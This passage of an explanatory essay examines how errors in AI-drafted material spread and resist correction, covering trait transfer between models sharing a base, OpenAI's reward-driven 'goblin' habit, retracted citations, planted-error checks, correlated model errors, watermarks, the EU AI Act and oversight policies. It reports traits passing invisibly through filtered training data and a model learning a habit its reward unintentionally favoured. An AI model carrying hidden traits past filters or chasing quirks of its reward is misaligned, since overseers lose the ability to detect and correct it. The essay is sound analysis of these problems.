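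The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. When the researchers used two unrelated models, the trait usually didn't transfer. They also proved a simplified version of this: if two models start with the same weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher overall. A trait is a pattern in the weights, and the same adjustments produce that pattern only in a model with matching weights.

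Because the effect depends on the two models sharing a base, it is more relevant inside an AI company than on the open web. A company often uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base, and a filter that reads the text would not remove a trait carried this way. The student model in the experiment was fine-tuned on data from a single teacher, while a web corpus mixes text from many models and people. No one has shown that ordinary web text transmits traits like this. A fact such as a five-year retention period can spread without this effect, since it appears in the visible text.

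### The spread of goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare example of a developer publishing the history of a quirk in its own models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increase alarming. Both words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

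ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting, which gave it a playful style, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average answer without the setting.

OpenAI then looked at the reward it had used to train the Nerdy style. It compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to be higher for outputs that contained them. The company had meant to reward playful language, but in terms of the curation formula, *w*(*x*) was slightly higher for outputs that mentioned goblins, and training repeated the selection many times.

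During training, creature words also increased in outputs without the Nerdy instructions, by almost the same proportion, although the reward applied only to outputs with them. OpenAI believes reusing model outputs made this worse. Some of the rewarded answers became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to produce the same words.

The measurements are good evidence that the habit spread beyond the setting. The evidence for the effect of reusing model output in training is less direct. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but it doesn't report training a comparison model without those examples. All the figures come from the company's own investigation.

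OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then, it had already started training GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the mentions.

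## Why errors outlast their discovery, and what can stop them

OpenAI knew which words it wanted to remove and controlled its training data, yet its next model mentioned goblins more often. A housing office that discovers its mistake has much less control. The manager can change "five" to "seven" in her policy in a minute, but every copy still has "five".

### What a correction doesn't reach

Suppose a resident asks for a six-year-old complaint file, learns that the office has destroyed it, and points to the regulation. The manager corrects the policy that afternoon, but she can't warn everyone who copied it because nobody has a list of them. The neighbouring town's staff may not know where their policy came from, so they could read about the mistake without realising that they share it. Developers have the same problem with copied skills. In Seddik's data, most copies missed later edits.

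By now, other work depends on the wrong number. The neighbouring town has set its archive software to five years, printed the period on its complaint form and rented enough storage for five years of files. If staff correct the sentence in the policy but forget the software, it will still delete the files after five years. Sometimes a rule also blocks a late correction, as when the California court left an order in force because nobody had objected in time.

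A trained model is even harder to correct. Researchers can change a single fact by adjusting a model's weights, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that in the models of the time the change often failed to carry over to related facts. A model edited to say that files must be kept for seven years might answer a direct question correctly and still draft a schedule that destroys them after five. In the paper's tests, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it gave Codex an instruction about goblins. But an office can write such a prompt only if it knows the model is wrong.

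### Retracted papers that authors still cite

Scientific journals have a formal procedure for withdrawing a faulty paper. The publisher retracts it, attaches a notice and leaves the record online so that readers can see what happened. Researchers often keep citing the paper anyway.

Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, described one such case in August 2026. A journal had retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for people with chronic lung disease in 2008, after an investigation confirmed that the data were false. Schneider and colleagues found that, 11 years later, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and other works had cited it favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Thousands of further articles cited those works. An author who relies on a review of the evidence may never open the original trial and so may never see the retraction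 notice.

Hu argues that science's ability to correct itself is falling behind. He calls a claim "synthetic consensus" when it seems credible mainly because people and software keep repeating it. Such a claim spreads without anyone rechecking the evidence, appears in several kinds of source (papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems), and gains authority with each reuse. Paper mills add thousands of suspect articles a year, and language models can summarise them at almost no cost. He says most AI models have no connection to the system that announces retractions.

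Whether correction is falling behind depends on how it scales. Suppose *N* new errors enter the literature each year and editors correct a fixed share *q* of the outstanding ones. The number of uncorrected errors then settles at

*N* / *q*.

If 1,000 new errors appear each year and editors correct 20% of the backlog annually, the backlog settles at 5,000. If the number of new errors doubles, it settles at 10,000. But if editors can make only 1,000 corrections a year, however many errors there are, 1,500 new errors a year will add 500 to the backlog every year without limit. Hu's description of overwhelmed editors fits the case with a fixed limit on corrections, but he doesn't measure the rate of new errors or of corrections.

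Hu's claim that a statement loses some of its uncertainty at each pass is also stronger than the evidence. The irrigation study found only a slight tendency of this kind, and in Liu's simulation the articles became more cautious. Hu's main historical example, the chemist Justus von Liebig's mistaken belief in the nutritional value of meat extract, dates from 1865, so slow correction long predates AI. The evidence that errors persist is much stronger than the evidence that AI has already made the problem worse.

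Publishers have tools for spreading corrections, including a public database of retractions and Crossmark, a button that shows whether a paper has an update. Hu says adoption is patchy and the standards are fragmented. He helps run two of the initiatives he recommends. In a reply to a reader, he attributed the delay partly to economic incentives, since everyone benefits from a corrected record but almost nobody is rewarded for correcting it.

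### Better checks at approval

Correcting the draft before anyone signs it avoids all these problems. A forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, can improve the check. For example, the housing manager could be required to enter the retention period herself and cite the relevant section of the regulation before the software shows her the draft.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions, which required people to decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants and a simulated AI, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with designs that simply showed a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more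 than others.

Deciding first doesn't protect people completely. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first and still picked up the network's bias, while the cadets who decided first often rejected good advice. Deciding first also takes time. A manager who approves two policies a month would spend a few extra minutes, but nobody could do it for every permission prompt in a long coding session.

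Another method is to plant errors. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners get practice and feedback, and they see threats often enough to keep expecting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Anthropic's vendor similarly used a planted command to measure the testers' detection rate, which was 13.6%.

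Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. If the approver catches real and planted errors at the same rate, then

total real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found.

Suppose an office plants ten errors in a year's drafts, and the manager catches four of them, along with two real errors. If she catches real errors at the same 40% rate, there were probably about five (2 / 0.4 = 5), so she missed about three.

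The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of misspelled values but only 31% of errors that required applying a rule. If an office planted only misspellings and its reviewers found three real errors of the harder kind, it would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had probably missed nearly seven. The software must also remove any planted error that the approver misses, or the test will add errors to approved documents.

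A program can check whether a cited article, court case or software package exists, without any human attention. Such a check would have caught react-codeshift when the skill first appeared in October 2025. After Eriksen published an empty package under that name in January, the same check would have passed, and a criminal could have registered a harmful package just as easily. A better check would also look at the package's age, maintainers and code. A reference should pass only if the program finds the article itself, because "Education governance and datafication" has an entry in Google Scholar even though the article doesn't exist.

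These checks are easy to run, but people have to sort out the false alarms, which outnumbered the real finds in Xu and colleagues' test. Confirming that a case exists also doesn't show that it supports the point it is cited for.

### Whether a machine checker shares the drafter's blind spots

A language model can check more than whether something exists, but it may accept "five years" for the same reason that the first model wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the checker from another company therefore helps less than one might expect.

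This is a good reason not to count two AI approvals as two independent checks, but the second can still be useful. The classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study was also a model. Its task differed from the drafter's because it only had to decide whether a particular command was dangerous.

The objection is much weaker when the checker works from an outside record. A program can retrieve the regulation and compare the two numbers without relying on how long towns usually keep complaint files. A model could also do the comparison if it were given the current regulation. Someone would still have to keep the collection of regulations up to date, and an error in it would affect every draft.

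### Owners, labels and expiry dates

Once people start copying a document, it helps to know where it came from. Many coding tools name the AI in each commit, and Liu and colleagues used these labels to find AI-written code. A team that discovers a recurring fault in one tool's code can use the same labels to find other places to check. Labeling takes almost no effort when the tool does it automatically.

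The label is also easy to lose. Developers can turn it off, and it is stored in the project's history, not in the file, so if someone copies only the file into another project, the new history will show the person who copied it. The label doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code, either.

Next to the retention period in its template, an office could cite the relevant section of the regulation and give the date someone last compared the two. The neighbouring town's clerk could then check the period against the regulation. The office could also name an owner in the template, preferably a post rather than a person who may leave, so that offices that copy it know whom to ask about errors. If they register their copies, the owner can write to them when the policy changes.

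An expiry date helps even when nobody registers, because it stays in the copy unless someone deletes it. The neighbouring town would have to renew its policy whether or not it had heard about the mistake. By the earlier copying formula, if people make one copy of each faulty policy a year and catch 14% of faults, each policy would have to expire within about 14 months for the fault to die out.

If templates expire every year and each takes half an hour to renew, an office with 300 of them needs 150 hours of staff time a year. Staff under pressure may renew them all without checking them, which would give any old error a new date. Nobody appears to have measured how well expiry dates work for AI-drafted templates. They make the most sense for numbers, legal references and software settings that can do damage while nobody is reading them, whereas a paragraph on the purpose of record-keeping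 can safely go years without renewal.

### Watermarks and other signs of origin

AI companies can mark text as the model generates it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one method, which slightly changes how the model chooses its words.

1. Each token determines a random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. The model becomes slightly more likely to choose the next token from the green list.
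3. A detector with the same key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

If the lists are equally long, about half of the tokens in a human text should be green. For a text with *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

About three in 100,000 human texts will score above 4. Suppose 70% of a watermarked text's tokens are green, and any pair of neighbouring tokens an editor changes goes back to an even chance of counting as green.

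| Neighbouring pairs that survive editing | Score for 1,000 tokens | Score for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Half | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| A quarter | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| A tenth | 1.3 | 0.6 |

A long policy can therefore lose half of its original word pairs and still show the watermark, but a short one can't. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark. The sentence with the five-year period has perhaps 15 tokens and would score only about 1.5 even without editing, so no detector will recognise it if a clerk copies it alone into another policy.

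Watermarks are also weak wherever the model has little choice of words. A program often works only if the next symbol is the expected one, so the model can't favour a green alternative. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice, asks for advice on marking software code and very short texts, since a mark would reduce the quality of short texts.

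Content credentials are a signed record, attached to a file, of who made the file and how they edited it. The signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record, but copying the text into a new document doesn't copy the record. Credentials therefore work better for photographs, which people usually pass on as files, than for text that people paste.

| Sign of origin | After light editing | After a complete paraphrase | After someone copies one sentence |
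|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Usually survives in a long text | Weak, and detectable only in a long text | Lost |
| Content credentials | Survive if the editing software keeps them | Lost if the text goes into a new file | Lost |
| AI label in code history | Survives in the same project | May survive in the old commits | Lost |
| The error itself | Survives | Often survives | Survives if it is in that sentence |

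The last row shows why marks can't replace checking. Most of the false claims that Graf and colleagues planted survived rewriting. If the manager corrects "five" to "seven", the corrected policy will carry almost the same watermark as the wrong one.

Watermarks mainly help developers who collect training data limit how much machine text they include. A watermark can also leave a trace in a model trained on the marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) could detect this trace when only 5% of the model's training data was watermarked. This would help a developer find out what its model had learned from, but would not remove what it had learned.

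Developers who use web archives from before 2022 don't have to detect AI-written text, because the dates are reliable evidence that ChatGPT didn't write the pages. But the archives get less useful every year as their contents go out of date. If the regulation changed from seven years to ten in 2024, they contain only the seven-year period. Developers can also filter by source and keep, say, only government sites. That removes a lot of commercial text, but the housing office's wrong policy would be on a site that the filter keeps.

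### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers automation bias, feedback loops and the marking of AI-generated content, but only some of these rules are in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems, including automation bias | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
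| Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, including feedback loops | The same dates |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(4) | Labels on deepfakes and some published AI text | 2 August 2026 |

High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive areas, such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and those that make products safe. A general assistant that drafts a town's records policy would probably not count. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider with a flawed older system will therefore have some reason not to change its design.

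The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, and to override or stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this confirmation for police and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

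Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, but some causes of the bias, such as workload and training, are in the organisation that uses it. The Act does require that organisation to appoint competent overseers. Enforcement will also be difficult, because a regulator can't prove that someone relied too much on a machine without knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. Vicente and Matute's experiments support their doubts, because many people followed the AI even though they had noticed its mistakes.

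The clause on feedback loops, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, applies only to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased output influences later input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains this feedback as a change in the data that the model itself causes. Software like the urn model fits the description if the law classes it as high-risk. A new general model that learns from web pages written with an older one doesn't, because neither model keeps learning after release. The July amendments also mention systems whose output influences later input. They allow providers and users to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to detect harmful bias, but don't require anyone to look for that bias.

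Marking is the most immediate of the three. Since 2 December 2026, the duty has applied to older generative systems as well as new ones, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), text that mixes human and AI writing can still count as AI-generated. But the guidelines exclude source code, comments that form part of it, configuration files, very short texts, and messages between machines that no person sees. The policy would therefore need a mark when it leaves the model, but the setting that makes the archive software delete files after five years would not.

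Companies can follow a voluntary code, published in its final version by the Commission in June, to show that they comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign it promise to make their marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities". This promise is realistic because no known marking method survives someone retyping a sentence.

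### Court orders and Wikipedia's rules

Some judges set their own rules without waiting for legislation. On 11 July 2025, less than two weeks after the appeals court's ruling in *Shahid*, Judge Craig Schwall of Fulton County, Georgia, issued an order on AI-assisted filings in his court. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, anyone who uses AI to prepare, draft or review a filing must name the tool and certify that they have independently checked the filing, including every citation. The order explicitly covers proposed orders, the documents through which invented cases got into the Georgia rulings. Penalties include dismissal of the case.

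The order makes lawyers promise to do what they already had to do. A federal court rule already makes them responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and federal judges have fined lawyers under it. One lawyer in Georgia cited nine invented cases and explained that he had meant to use the AI's text "only as a framework". The judge fined him $1,000, sent him on a course about AI and made him pay the other side's costs. A certificate might prompt a busy lawyer to open the cases, or the lawyer might paste it in without checking them. There seems to be no study of which happens more often. Requiring a copy of each cited case would be a stronger test, but it would take more paper and time.

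Wikipedia restricts the use of AI in drafting. In November 2025, its English edition adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stricter rules against AI-generated content*, describes a stricter version from March that also covers text added to existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest small edits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) mentions a further exception for translating whole articles.

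Wikipedia editors approved the ban by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. One reason was workload. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, an editor says that reports about AI text were overwhelming volunteers. A model can produce an article in seconds, but a volunteer may need an hour to check its sources. The ban lets volunteers delete such articles sooner, though they may also delete accurate and useful text.

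They may misjudge human writers too. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports the policy's warning that some people write like language models. In February 2026, Wikipedia's German edition adopted its own broad ban, which also exempts machine translation.

Developers use Wikipedia so heavily that a single article can improve many models if it is correct or damage them if it is wrong. The English edition's rules on AI text exempt translation, which is reasonable for large editions with many editors who can compare the translation with the original. In a language with few volunteers, translation is probably the main way AI text gets in, and the English edition's rules don't apply there anyway.

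### Whether oversight rules make faulty systems look safe

Most of these rules depend on a person checking the machine. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people usually can't. The rules also do harm, because a government can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it, who may then get the blame when it fails.

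One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of a commercial risk score. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the company calculated it. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use the score as long as they received written warnings about its limits and didn't let it decide the sentence. The safeguard therefore depended on judges' ability to give the score the right weight, which the court assumed but didn't test.

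Green proposes that institutions oversee algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Someone could accept Green's evidence and still want a human reviewer. Review worked well for dictated medical notes, where the reviewers had time and a recording to compare with, so the failures elsewhere may be a reason to improve the conditions for review rather than abandon it. A named official also gives people someone to appeal to. Laux and Ruschemeier keep human oversight and try to strengthen it through better standards. Green would presumably reply that agencies rarely provide the conditions that review needs. He points out in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers often have many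 cases and a tight schedule.

His own proposal could fail in a similar way. An agency might ask a model to draft the justification, and officials might approve it without reading the sources. But outsiders found the false references in all five official documents described earlier, so public review worked better than internal approval in these cases.

A small town could hardly afford to write a justification for using AI to draft its records policy, and few people would read it. A state archive could do the work once for every town. It could ask the model for 50 retention periods the archive already knows, plant some wrong periods in drafts for a group of records managers, and publish how many errors the model made and how many of the planted errors the managers caught.
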